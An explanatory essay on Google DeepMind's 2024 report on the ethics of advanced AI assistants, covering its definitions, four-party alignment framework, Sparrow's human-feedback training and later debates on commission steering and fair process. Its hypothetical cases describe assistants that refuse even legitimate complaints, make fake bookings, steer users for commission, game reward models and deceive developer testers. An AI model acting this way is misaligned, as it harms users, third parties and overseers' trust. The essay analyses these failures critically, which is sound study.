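# The ethics of advanced AI assistants as studied at Google DeepMind

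## What the 2024 report is and where it came from

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, is a book-length study of AI systems that take a request in ordinary language, then plan and carry out the steps for the user. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published it on 19 April 2024. In a blog post that day, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) described it as the first systematic treatment of the ethical and social questions such systems raise, and as one of the laboratory's largest ethical foresight projects.

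Fifty-seven people signed the report. Most worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and the title page lists only five with no Google affiliation: one each from University College London, Delft University of Technology, the University of Edinburgh and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, plus one independent researcher. That ratio matters to anyone who uses the report as a standard, because Google sells the kind of product it discusses. The journalist Justin Hendrix (2024) pointed out in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AI assistants as core to the company's vision in May 2024, within a month of the report's publication.

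The report has twenty chapters in six parts. The first part is an introduction, and the second explains what assistants are and how they work. The third covers value alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit the right goals and values, and treats it as a relation between assistant, user, developer and society. It also covers user well-being, safety (accidents that come from incompetence or misdirected goals), and malicious uses such as cyberattacks and personalised disinformation. The fourth part is about the individual user, with chapters on influence, human-like design, relationships, trust and privacy. The fifth is about society and covers cooperation between assistants, unequal access, misinformation, jobs, the environment, and the shortage of tests that cover more than the model itself. The final part makes recommendations.

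### What counts as an assistant

The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface. Its function is "to plan and execute sequences of actions on the user's behalf", in one or more areas, "in line with the user's expectations".

Booking a restaurant illustrates the definition. When a user wants a table this evening, the assistant notices that it needs more information, asks about cuisine, location and time, and checks the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web and presents options. Once the user has chosen, it fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's website. Unlike a calculator or a translation program, which works in a predetermined way, the assistant decides how to reach the goal. Gabriel and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" because the goal has to come from the user. They do not claim that the system has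 beliefs or desires.

An assistant does not satisfy the clause about expectations if it follows an instruction by a method the user would find surprising, even when it completes the task. It should behave predictably and check with the user before trying something unusual.

This definition rests on two choices. The first is to define an assistant by its function, roughly what its designers intend it to do, rather than by how well it performs. Suppose an assistant sends an email that its user would never have wanted. Under this definition, it is still an assistant, but it is malfunctioning. If "assistant" meant any system that performs tasks as its user expects, the system would stop being an assistant when it failed, and nobody could call it a bad assistant. Human job titles work the same way, since a sales assistant who recommends the wrong product is still a sales assistant.

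The definition also makes no moral judgment. The authors could have required that an assistant promote its user's well-being or help people make better choices. They declined because the study of these systems was young and reasonable people disagree about which goals an assistant may pursue. Calling a product an assistant therefore describes its job, not whether it does any good. One drawback is that outsiders know a designer's intentions mostly from what the company says. Another is that the definition covers only what the product is meant to do for its user, while the company may also intend it to hold attention or sell subscriptions.

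### A method built on foresight

Gabriel and colleagues describe their approach as "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because much of the technology it deals with did not yet exist when they wrote. They did not wait because, as scholars of technology have long argued, by the time an invention's effects are certain, it is usually too late to change course. "Sociotechnical" means that they examine the system together with the people who use it and the institutions around it, because they think the moral character of a technology shows most fully at that wider level. The speculation is also meant to be based on evidence, and the chapters draw on psychology, economics and computer science as well as philosophy. One stated aim was to inform the ethics and safety work of the people who build and release assistants.

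*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discusses its limitations fairly frankly. Because it was written at a particular moment, it will have missed risks that only use can reveal. Subject experts wrote most of it, so they expect blind spots and recommend participatory research that would include other people with a stake in the outcome. They also recommend experiments to clarify "empirical conjectures". This matters most for the report's predictions. A prediction that some design feature will make users dependent needs data, and in 2024 there was often little of it, while an argument that an assistant ought not to deceive its user can be judged on its reasoning. The report does not list its authors' employment by a developer among its limitations.

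### Earlier work at DeepMind

The report's philosophical groundwork includes an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which divided the alignment problem into a technical half (how to make an agent reliably do what it ought to do) and a normative half (what it ought to do). Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical half now and load in whatever values society settles on later, because the choice of method may limit which values can be loaded in. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This structure fits moral theories on which we should maximise something, such as happiness. It is much less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which are claims that hold even when overriding them would raise the total.

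The same paper separates six things that people might mean when they ask for an aligned AI, and finds trouble with each.

| Target | What the agent does | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | People choose things that hurt them, and those with few chances in life learn to want less |
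| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still have cruel or self-destructive aims |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | Theft might be in my interest, and interests conflict between people |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about values, and about who should choose them |

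Gabriel prefers the last, in the form of principles that let users direct the AI within limits. People disagree about what those principles should be, but Gabriel argues that they don't need to agree on the true morality, only on a fair way to choose principles while they go on disagreeing. He adds that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it.

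The paper considers three ways to choose principles for AI. The first looks for existing common ground, most plausibly in human rights, though human rights doctrine mainly governs how states treat individuals and is hard to turn into guidance for software. The second uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and asks what rules people would pick for AI if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. The answer probably differs for a personal assistant and for a system that runs public services. The third combines people's actual views, by calculation or by voting and debate. Calculation is limited by theorems from social choice theory, which show that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one breaks some mild condition of reasonableness. The paper does not choose among the three. Its discussion of the six targets deals mainly with one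 person and one agent, a restriction that the 2024 report drops.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) followed with a list of 21 risks from language models, the programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and that now underlie most assistants. It classed each risk as observed or anticipated. Of its six risk areas, the one closest to the 2024 report concerns conversation. People may overestimate a system that seems human and rely on it unsafely, and a system they trust has new opportunities to manipulate them or draw out private information. The paper deliberately did not weigh benefits, and it left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away.

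DeepMind then used part of the catalogue to train a chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented Sparrow, which answered questions with the help of Google Search and had 23 written rules to follow. Four of the rules, which the team took from the 2021 catalogue's section on human-like systems, barred Sparrow from pretending to have a body, building a relationship with the user, claiming feelings or opinions, and pretending to have a human identity or life history. Five researchers, including Gabriel and Laura Weidinger, co-wrote the catalogue, the Sparrow paper and the 2024 report.

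### Human feedback training

A language model that predicts the next word has no particular tendency to be helpful or to follow rules. Human feedback training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to give it one. In Sparrow's case it went like this:

1. The team started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and gave it a handwritten sample conversation to imitate.
2. Paid raters read unfinished conversations and picked the best of several possible replies. In a separate task, a rater saw one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether it had.
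3. From these judgements the team trained two "reward models". One predicts how much raters will like a reply, and the other estimates the probability that a conversation broke a given rule.
4. The chatbot wrote replies, the reward models scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that high-scoring replies became more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model kept it from collapsing into a single reply that always scored well.
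5. Raters went to work on the improved version, and the cycle began again.

Step 4 searches for the policy $\pi$ (the chatbot's way of choosing words) that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D},\,s\sim\pi}[R(s\mid c)]$, the average reward $R$ for a reply $s$ in a conversation $c$ drawn from the training mix $\mathcal{D}$. For Sparrow, $R$ combined the preference score with the average score across the rules, and added programmed rewards for valid and concise replies.

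The chatbot therefore learns to satisfy a prediction of what raters would say. Gabriel and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. If a reward model has learned to spot hate speech by the presence of words for social groups, a chatbot can score well by producing hate speech without those words.

The results were good for the time. People trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and when it answered a factual question with evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. But Glaese and colleagues also found that training on raters' preferences alone made replies more popular and rule-breaking more frequent. Only training on both preferences and rules produced replies that people liked and that followed the rules. The raters did not represent everyone, since all of them were native English speakers living in the United Kingdom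 with a university degree. Even so, they agreed on the best of three replies only 67% of the time. The team said its rules would need to be expanded substantially before any real-world use.

### Gemini in 2026

Another of Sparrow's rules barred it from claiming to act in the world, because it could only converse and could not, for instance, send an email. Google's current assistant, Gemini, has no such restriction. Gemini is both a family of AI models and the app that runs on them, and the 2024 report counted it among the earliest advanced assistants.

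The case is much stronger now. By August 2026 the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users and could trigger actions in more than 40 other apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The app includes Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock and "takes action on your behalf and is under your direction", according to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026). That description is close to the report's definition. Google released a new model to paying subscribers in October (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026) and three more models in November. It also began to roll out Tasks, a feature that can make phone calls and payments for users in the United States, as EconoTimes reported in *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026).

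Google builds Gemini into Android, Chrome, Search and its Workspace office software, and has been using it to replace the older Google Assistant. SiliconANGLE concludes that a meaningful share of those billion users came to Gemini by default, without seeking out an assistant, and notes that Google has not explained what it counts as a monthly user.

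## Whose interests an assistant must serve

When an assistant books a hotel room, the booking affects more people than its user. The company behind the assistant may collect a fee, one hotel gains a guest that another loses, and some other traveller no longer gets the room. In the 2024 report's chapter on value alignment, Gabriel and colleagues discuss what each party can fairly expect and conclude that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users.

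For years, AI safety researchers worried mainly that systems would not follow instructions. Models now follow them fairly well, which exposes a different problem. What a user asks for also affects other people, so alignment is "really a multi-party question", as Gabriel told Hendrix.

### What the user wants

The six targets for alignment that Gabriel listed in 2020, from instructions to values, can lead an assistant to handle the same request differently. If a traveller types "cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday", an assistant that follows the literal instruction books a 5 a.m. departure with two changes because it costs €4 less than the direct flight. One that follows what the traveller meant books the direct flight. An assistant that follows revealed preferences looks at the traveller's past behaviour, and if the traveller tends to accept upgrades late at night, it shows an offer at 11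 p.m.

Informed preferences are what the traveller would choose after learning the relevant facts, such as that the direct airline charges €60 for a cabin bag. An assistant that serves the traveller's interests might point out that the rent is overdue. An assistant that aims at values also has to consider other people, which matters if the traveller is going to Lisbon to harass a former partner.

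The further an assistant moves from the literal request, the more it needs to know about the person and the more often it will overrule what they typed. Companies also have a practical reason to stop at revealed preferences, since clicks and ratings are cheap to collect. Gabriel and colleagues observe that existing alignment work relies heavily on such signals, which they think fall short in several ways. A preference can be underspecified, as when a click on a hotel does not show whether the traveller liked the price or the pool. It can rest on a mistake, as with the cabin bag, or harm the person. People with few options also learn to want less, so a wheelchair user who has given up looking for accessible rooms leaves a booking history with no sign of wanting one.

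A record of one user's preferences also leaves out everyone else. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of online misinformation, which they link to the pursuit of user "engagement". Some researchers have looked for better signals, such as whether people think, on reflection, that their time with a product was well spent, but these signals still reflect only the user's interests.

Many commentators would protect other people with a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they harm others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice". This approach doesn't settle who sets the bounds or account for the company that built the assistant.

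### The four parties

Gabriel and colleagues therefore treat alignment as "tetradic", a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" includes the assistant among the parties it considers because the assistant's goals can conflict with the user's, as when a recommendation system learns to keep people watching. It assumes that assistants have no moral standing and so cannot be wronged. Users have preferences, interests and values, and they sometimes use an assistant in ways its designers never intended. Developers include companies, states, research groups and individuals. Most want to satisfy their users, but companies also need revenue, states have national priorities, and a lone programmer may want to build a reputation.

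Society includes users and non-users, who belong to many groups with different interests. At a minimum, an assistant should not impose certain burdens on these groups. Gabriel and colleagues raise the possibility that it should also support shared goals such as fair practices and legitimate institutions. They would also let the term "society" cover other societies, animals, the environment and future generations, but they leave those claims for later study.

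*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that a balance among the assistant, its user, its developer and society is unlikely to arise on its own. Competition may reward assistants that people like but that do little for their well-being. A company may profit from making users dependent on its product. Harm to non-users is easy to overlook when each person bears only a little. An assistant can also be insensitive to local values.

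### Eight ways to fail

Gabriel and colleagues consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, which can happen in six ways. They also consider it misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting any other party, which they call misalignment "simpliciter". For example, a travel assistant might earn commission from hotels, keep its users' travel histories and passport details, and write a false bad review for a user who thinks it will win a refund.

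| The failure | How the travel assistant could commit it |
|---|---|
| Favours the assistant over the user | Its training rewarded completed bookings, so it hurries a hesitant traveller into a trip |
| Favours the assistant over society | To be sure of completing a booking, it reserves rooms at six hotels and leaves five of them empty |
| Favours the user over society | It writes the false review, which costs the hotel money and misleads later guests |
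| Favours the developer over the user | It recommends a worse hotel that pays more commission, or uses the travel history to work out how much this user will pay |
| Favours the developer over society | It hides every hotel that pays no commission, and small hotels close |
| Favours society over the user | To prevent false reviews, it refuses to write any complaint, including a true one about bedbugs |
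| Harms the user, with no gain to the others | A fault deletes the request for a wheelchair-accessible room |
| Harms society, with no gain to the others | Skewed training data leads it to describe safe districts as dangerous |

Of the assistant's three known habits, the false review is clearly a failure. Keeping passport details may be fine, because many users would rather not retype them, but it becomes a failure when the company keeps them for its own purposes and the user bears the risk. The commission is harder to judge. A reviewer would have to test for the other failures in the table, since the three habits do not show whether the assistant has them.

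An assistant's refusal to write complaints is easy to miss because developers usually address misuse by making the assistant refuse. If a developer tests only for false reviews, an assistant that refuses to help anyone with a complaint will get a perfect score.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and one of the report's authors, gave Hendrix the case of a user who wants a quiet restaurant for an anniversary. The assistant makes 50 more bookings under invented names so that the other tables stay empty. It is hard to say whether this favours the user or the assistant's own goal, because the user gets a quiet dinner but would probably be appalled to learn how. Since the request itself was harmless, the developer needs to limit the methods an assistant may use, not just what users may ask for.

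An assistant that passes all eight tests may still not be aligned. Gabriel and colleagues leave open whether avoiding harm amounts to doing good, and say only that most researchers would regard avoiding these failures as necessary for alignment.

### Why the developer's losses do not count

An assistant could favour one of the four parties over another in twelve ways. The list includes six of these, and the user or society loses out in all six.

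Gabriel and colleagues use the example of strong privacy protection to explain why the developer is absent. Users value it, but it keeps useful data from the company and may leave it without a sustainable business. They regard that as a commercial problem and write that such a system might be "value-aligned but not commercially viable". They also ask how else to encourage the development of a beneficial product if nobody can make money from it.

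They also see nothing wrong with a user ignoring the assistant's goals, because the assistant has no moral standing. That reason does not apply to developers, who are people or groups of people. The argument about developers has to be that a company has no moral claim to its users' data or to a profit.

That seems right for ordinary commercial losses, but it is less convincing when the user cheats. Suppose the travel company pays refunds itself and the assistant helps a user forge a receipt. This defrauds the company, but it fits the list only if fraud against companies counts as a harm to society. Gabriel and colleagues call the unlisted cases morally ambiguous, and "in some cases" less problematic, so their view allows for this one. The list also omits an assistant that deceives its own developer's testers, though this would presumably count once the deception harmed users or society.

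### How much commission is too much

The first six tests all depend on the word "disproportionately". Gabriel and colleagues think intuition will often be enough to spot a breach, but some invented figures show where it fails.

An assistant is choosing which of two equally good hotels to recommend. Hotel A pays the travel company €20 for a booking and Hotel B pays €70, so the company earns €50 more if the user books Hotel B. Let $d$ be the extra price in euros that the user pays at Hotel B, and let $\lambda$ be the weight that the assistant's ranking gives to a euro of commission compared with a euro of the user's money. The assistant recommends Hotel B when $50\lambda > d$.

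| Extra cost to the user ($d$) | Gain to the company | Combined gain or loss | Hotel B wins if $\lambda$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €50 | €30 loss | 1.6 |
| €5 | €50 | €45 gain | 0.1 |
| €0 | €50 | €50 gain | 0 |

If Hotel B costs the user €80 more, recommending it is wrong under almost any principle, because the user loses more than the company makes. If it costs €5 more, a simple sum of gains and losses favours Hotel B. Over a million bookings, users would lose €5 million and the company would gain €50 million, and few travellers would notice. Most would still object if they believed the assistant was looking for the best deal for them. The company could pay each user €10 out of its €50 and leave both sides better off, which suggests that the wrong is taking the user's money without asking. If Hotel B costs no more, the user loses nothing, and it is hard to see which of the eight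 failures would apply.

In the last column, an assistant with $\lambda = 0.5$ recommends the right hotel when the price difference is €80 and the wrong one when it is €5, so a test that uses only large price differences will miss the steering.

Experiments have found steering even when the price difference is much larger. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a soft nudge. In the paper's own experiments, adding a short request to the user's question cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This is an easy defence for users who already suspect a problem.

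A company's own statistics may not reveal whether its assistant is steering customers against their interests. Platforms commonly run A/B tests, which show different groups of customers different versions of a message and compare how many in each group book. *TourMart* (2026), a proposed method for auditing AI travel agents, points out that such a test gives the same result whether a message steered the traveller to a worse hotel with a higher commission or to a better match.

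The conflict also persists as models improve. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a more capable model can interpret a shopper's requirements more accurately, which improves both the product comparison and the information available for matching adverts to that comparison. Google reports using both the user's query and the generated answer to place adverts in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. US Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

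### Helpful, honest and harmless

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic had already proposed a simpler standard, under which an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant answers harmless questions efficiently, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, including about itself, and does not feign mental states. A harmless one avoids causing offence or giving dangerous help, and takes care in sensitive areas. All three criteria are based on human interests. Honesty, for instance, matters because it makes the assistant more helpful and prevents harm.

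Gabriel and colleagues accept that the standard has worked well for chatbots. They object, among other things, that its examples come mostly from answering questions and so leave out harms that build up over long use or that arise between people who have an assistant and people who do not.

A deeper objection is that Askell and colleagues don't define "interests", yet assume the assistant can always follow the balance of the user's interests. Health, education and happiness may all be part of a good life, and they can conflict. If someone's wishes are bad for their long-term health, the standard gives no way to choose between their wishes and their health.

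Conflicts between people are even harder to resolve. An assistant that secures a scarce opportunity for its user may take it from someone else, and an honest answer to one person can reveal private information about another. Askell and colleagues propose that the system serve the interests of the group. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that weighing everyone's interests is always right, because doing so could override people's rights and because it is presumably acceptable for an assistant to favor its own user somewhat.

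They also find the standard rather flat because it largely leaves out justice, compassion, beauty and truth as things worth pursuing for their own sake. They concede that this objection can be overstated, since a rich enough account of human interests would include much of what is missing. Their remaining objection is about legitimacy, because a developer may choose sensible values and still have no good answer when asked who gave it the right to decide.

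The travel assistant example shows what the four-party view adds. The false review is dishonest and harmful, so it fails the older standard. The €5 commission is harder to catch. The recommendation is helpful, everything the assistant says about Hotel B may be true, and €5 is hardly a harm. An honest assistant would have to admit to the commission if the user asked, but the older standard gives a reviewer no reason to ask what the company earned.

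The older standard does have one practical advantage, because a rater can apply it to a single reply without knowing what commission each hotel pays, which the reply alone can't show.

### Who decides what is fair

Gabriel and colleagues decide what is disproportionate using principles that result from a fair process of public deliberation and that people actively endorse. These principles may differ between uses and places. Participatory surveys, democratic debate and experiments with hypothetical choices could all help to find them.

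For now, developers have much of the say over whose interests an assistant must serve. Governments are best placed to make law, but Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the principles used in training are often opaque and draw on developers' private decisions as well as policy guidelines and human rights documents. Their examples include Sparrow, DeepMind's own rule-following chatbot. Paid raters provide some outside judgement, but their preferences may shape how a model treats people quite unlike them, and averaging their ratings hides minority views.

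Human rights offer a minimum standard in the meantime. Google DeepMind (2020) noted that they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. However, a travel company cannot use them to decide whether €5 is too much.

Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) makes the fullest case for fair process. The two, who both worked on the 2024 report, argue that aligning AI with human intentions, or with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, fails for two reasons. Both targets are incomplete, since they give too little guidance to systems that operate in many areas and affect many parties. Both also rest on the wrong kind of justification, because they overlook the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people they affect. The fact that an assistant did what its user intended, for example, gives a hotel owner no reason to accept a false review. Gabriel and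 Keeling think only principles from a fair process can meet this need in a society whose members disagree about values.

That is a good reason to prefer publicly agreed principles to a company's own, but it is less help to a developer that plans to release a product next month and has no such principles available. The developer could try to work out what fair deliberation would produce. Gabriel and Franklin suggest something similar in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, with impartial deliberation as a way to identify principles and guide an AI system's moral reasoning. For now, though, it is usually the developer who has to work out what that deliberation would produce.

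The Durham University philosopher LaCroix criticises the fair-process view in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources: objectives that poorly represent what people want, unequal information, and conflict over whose interests count. Agreeing on a procedure addresses only the third. The hotel-ranking formula may still represent the agreed principle poorly, and people outside the company may be unable to check it. LaCroix also doubts that any real institution can be fully legitimate, because people with more power, expertise and information will always have more influence.

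Gabriel and Keeling ask which principles a system should follow, while the points about objectives and information concern whether it follows them. The point about power is more damaging because, if the process gives the principles their authority, they have less of it when large companies dominate that process. Elections are also imperfect but still confer some authority, and LaCroix agrees that fair procedures can reduce conflict over who decides. He wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this, which suits a standard based on proportion.

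Somebody would also have to apply any agreed principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that in a substantial part of the data used to train models on human preferences, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. Annotators then use their own judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes ways to measure this discretion, applies them to two sets of training data, and concludes that current methods allow too much discretion with too little scrutiny. The process risks "alignment-washing", or giving a false impression of ethical compliance. Even if a public assembly agreed that recommendations must serve the traveller, a paid annotator would still decide whether a €5 difference breaks the rule.

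### What public input has produced

Some evidence suggests that the procedure people use to choose principles for AI affects which ones they choose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Some knew their own position when they chose a principle for an AI system, and others chose without knowing it, behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Those behind the veil more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk did. This supports the veil as a method, though controlled experiments differ greatly from public decisions about a product.

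For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it intends. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by their disagreements. According to a summary on the website Longterm Wiki, it deferred or set aside others on grounds of principle or feasibility.

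So public input can alter a developer's rules, but OpenAI had written the rules, ran the survey and chose the changes. A survey also records people's existing views without letting them hear one another's reasons and perhaps change their minds, as deliberation would. As of 2026, the literature contains more arguments about participation than results from it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the unsettled question of whether the affected people should decide at all, or whether experts in ethics should decide instead.

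### The developer as judge in its own case

Whoever writes the principles, the developer will usually be the first to judge whether its product meets them. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026), a philosopher at LMU Munich, gives the best argument against leaving that judgment to the developer alone. He starts from Gabriel and Keeling's four parties and concentrates on systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense. He argues that when people rely on an assistant over time, its developer is a fiduciary, who must act in another's interest as a trustee does.

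A trustee who puts trust money into a business she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets its own revenue shape what users see can breach its duty of loyalty before anyone is harmed. This covers the case that the eight tests miss, in which the assistant recommends Hotel B because it pays the company more, at no extra cost to the user. A developer's assurance that nobody lost out is therefore irrelevant, since a conflicted judgement is unreliable even when it is correct.

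The argument applies only if users are vulnerable to the developer's choices and come to rely on them, and the developer has undertaken to act for the user. Lange thinks a developer can do this through the design of the product. A general assistant that someone has used for months, and that holds a good deal of personal information, meets these conditions, though a single hotel search probably does not.

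A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict so that it cannot affect decisions or, if that fails, stop the activity. To neutralise the conflict in an AI company, Lange would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those whose design decisions affect users, bring in independent review, record the reasons for each decision, and make clear who is accountable for it.

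Commission is the easier case. The company can keep fee data out of the ranking software, so that $\lambda$ is zero, and let an outsider check. Lange's harder case is an assistant rewarded in training for keeping users engaged. The developer's interest is then part of what the system learned, and it is hard to separate from the rest with current methods. If it cannot be separated, the duty requires the developer to stop, which would be drastic for much of the industry.

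Critics of a broader proposal, to treat digital platforms in general as fiduciaries, object that such companies have a built-in conflict of interest and that nobody could enforce the duty on that scale. They also fear that the label would displace stronger regulation. Lange limits the claim to long-term assistants and offers it alongside regulation, but the conflict remains, and the company would run most of the remedies itself. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a blunter critic, who says that alignment work at companies often becomes "product development in disguise". Gabriel and colleagues, most of them Google employees, include two ways of favouring the developer in their list of failures, but their chapter doesn't assign anyone outside the company to decide when Google has committed one.

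In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourced values, training on human feedback and training on written principles, and find that none of them makes an AI system's output legitimate where reasonable people disagree. They would focus on making AI answerable to the people it affects, through oversight after the fact, rather than on how the public can help train it. Unelected officials and car designers already make contested decisions for other people. Schuster and Kilov think the public can accept those decisions because elected bodies oversee them indirectly and because the decision-makers can give reasons that others can challenge. For the travel assistant, that would mean a regulator with access to the ranking formula, and a traveller who can find out why the assistant chose Hotel B and claim back the €5.

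## Judging an assistant's effect on well-being and relationships

Several of the eight failures involve harm to the user, and testing for harm requires some idea of what is good for a person. Philosophers disagree about what that is. In the 2024 report's chapter on well-being, Gabriel and colleagues describe three main theories, which could lead an assistant to treat the same user quite differently.

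### Three theories and one dessert

Suppose a 60-year-old man with type 2 diabetes asks his assistant to add a dessert to his dinner order every night and to stop reminding him to walk. He enjoys the desserts, but he has also told the assistant that he wants to be fit enough to travel when he retires.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist assistant would weigh the man's enjoyment each evening against the suffering that illness might bring later, and would look for a low-sugar dessert he likes just as much. Critics reply that some things, such as a real accomplishment, are good for us apart from any pleasure they bring. They also object that hedonists count a cruel pleasure the same as an innocent one.

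Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, but this leaves open which wants count. If the man's immediate wants count, the assistant orders the dessert and drops the reminders. If what matters is how he wants his life to go overall, his travel plans carry more weight, and the assistant might bring them up. Some desire theorists count only his informed preferences, which could justify ignoring what he actually said based on a guess about what he would want if he were better informed. Desire theories also have trouble accounting for things that would be good for him but that he doesn't yet want. He might love a walking group that he has never thought of joining, but an assistant that serves only his existing wants has little reason to suggest it.

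Under an objective list theory, some things are good for people however they feel about them. Such a list might include knowledge, deep relationships and pleasure. If health is on it, the assistant has a reason to keep up the reminders even if the man never comes to care about walking. But the dessert is also good for him, because it gives him pleasure, so someone has to decide how much each item matters and whether they may overrule him.

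Gabriel and colleagues ask developers to be open about which conception of well-being their designs assume and to allow for cultural differences, but they don't choose among the three themselves. A reviewer can at least ask developers to show their assumption in writing.

They also take no position on whether assistants should raise well-being, though they hold that assistants should not reduce it. The chapter on well-being gives no real argument for stopping there, but the chapter on relationships gives one for a similar restraint. Reasonable people disagree about what a good relationship with an assistant would be, so that chapter is meant only to identify bad ones, and users are left to work out the rest.

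Avoiding harm is a harder test to apply than it sounds, because harm is always relative to some alternative. Suppose an assistant keeps a lonely man company for an evening and leaves him as lonely as before. It has not harmed him if he would otherwise have watched television alone, but it may have harmed him if he would otherwise have phoned his sister.

### Why minutes and ratings mislead

Researchers measure well-being either by asking people how happy or satisfied they are, or by recording observable things such as income and education. Groups are hard to compare with either method, because people from different cultures may use the same answer scale differently and may care more or less about what the researchers record. Each measure also assumes a view of what well-being is. The U-index, for example, tracks how much time people spend in an unpleasant state, because most practical interventions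 aim to reduce suffering. An assistant could improve its user's score on that index without adding meaning to the user's life.

Nobody can observe well-being directly, so every measure of it is a proxy, and the convenient ones are often weak. Income is easy to record, but a higher income often doesn't make people more satisfied with their lives. Health is also a weaker proxy than one might expect. In one study of people towards the end of life, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being.

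Time spent and satisfaction ratings are even more convenient measures, but usage logs don't show whether a person spends two hours a day with an assistant because it is useful or because they cannot stop. People usually rate a reply as soon as they get it, before the advice has had any consequences.

People also adapt to their tools. When researchers deliberately degraded a search system, its users found what they wanted just as often, because they changed how they searched to compensate. Anyone who measured only their success would have missed that the system had got worse. Similarly, a user whose wants have gradually changed to fit what an assistant offers will truthfully report that it gives them what they want.

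### What a good relationship requires

The relationships chapter covers more than interactions because an assistant that converses, remembers and stays around for years can give its user a sense of connection that an appliance such as a washing machine does not. Gabriel and colleagues take four values from human relationships, such as friendships or those between doctor and patient, and match each value with a risk.

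| Value | What it asks of a relationship | The matching risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Its burdens should not consistently outweigh the good it does | Direct emotional or physical harm |
| Flourishing | It leaves people room to become who they want to be | Stunted personal development |
| Autonomy | People act on motives of their own | Exploited emotional dependence |
| Care | The more powerful party attends to the other's needs | Material dependence on a product that its maker may withdraw |

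Direct harm is the most familiar of these four risks. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner recommended a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. Users in such cases are often trying to provoke a bad answer, and developers can look for many of these failures before release. The other three risks develop slowly and may never be visible in any single reply.

An assistant that is too easy to get along with could hinder its users' personal development. One user of Replika, a companion chatbot, liked that a robot had no family or friends to deal with. If an assistant always agrees with its users, they lose a reason to question their own assumptions. They may also come to expect the same ease from other people and find them disappointing. This was a conjecture in 2024, and researchers have since begun to test it.

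Gabriel and colleagues call a user emotionally dependent if they find it very hard or impossible to part with the assistant. Such a user might agree to things they would otherwise refuse, such as handing over more private data. The relationship is also one-sided. A friend who exploits someone risks their anger or the loss of their respect, but an assistant has no feelings that its user could appeal to. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers never deliberately create dependence, for instance by having the assistant claim that it missed its user. They also want tests for dependence that arises by accident, and suggest borrowing the professional norms of therapists, which combine friendliness with emotional distance.

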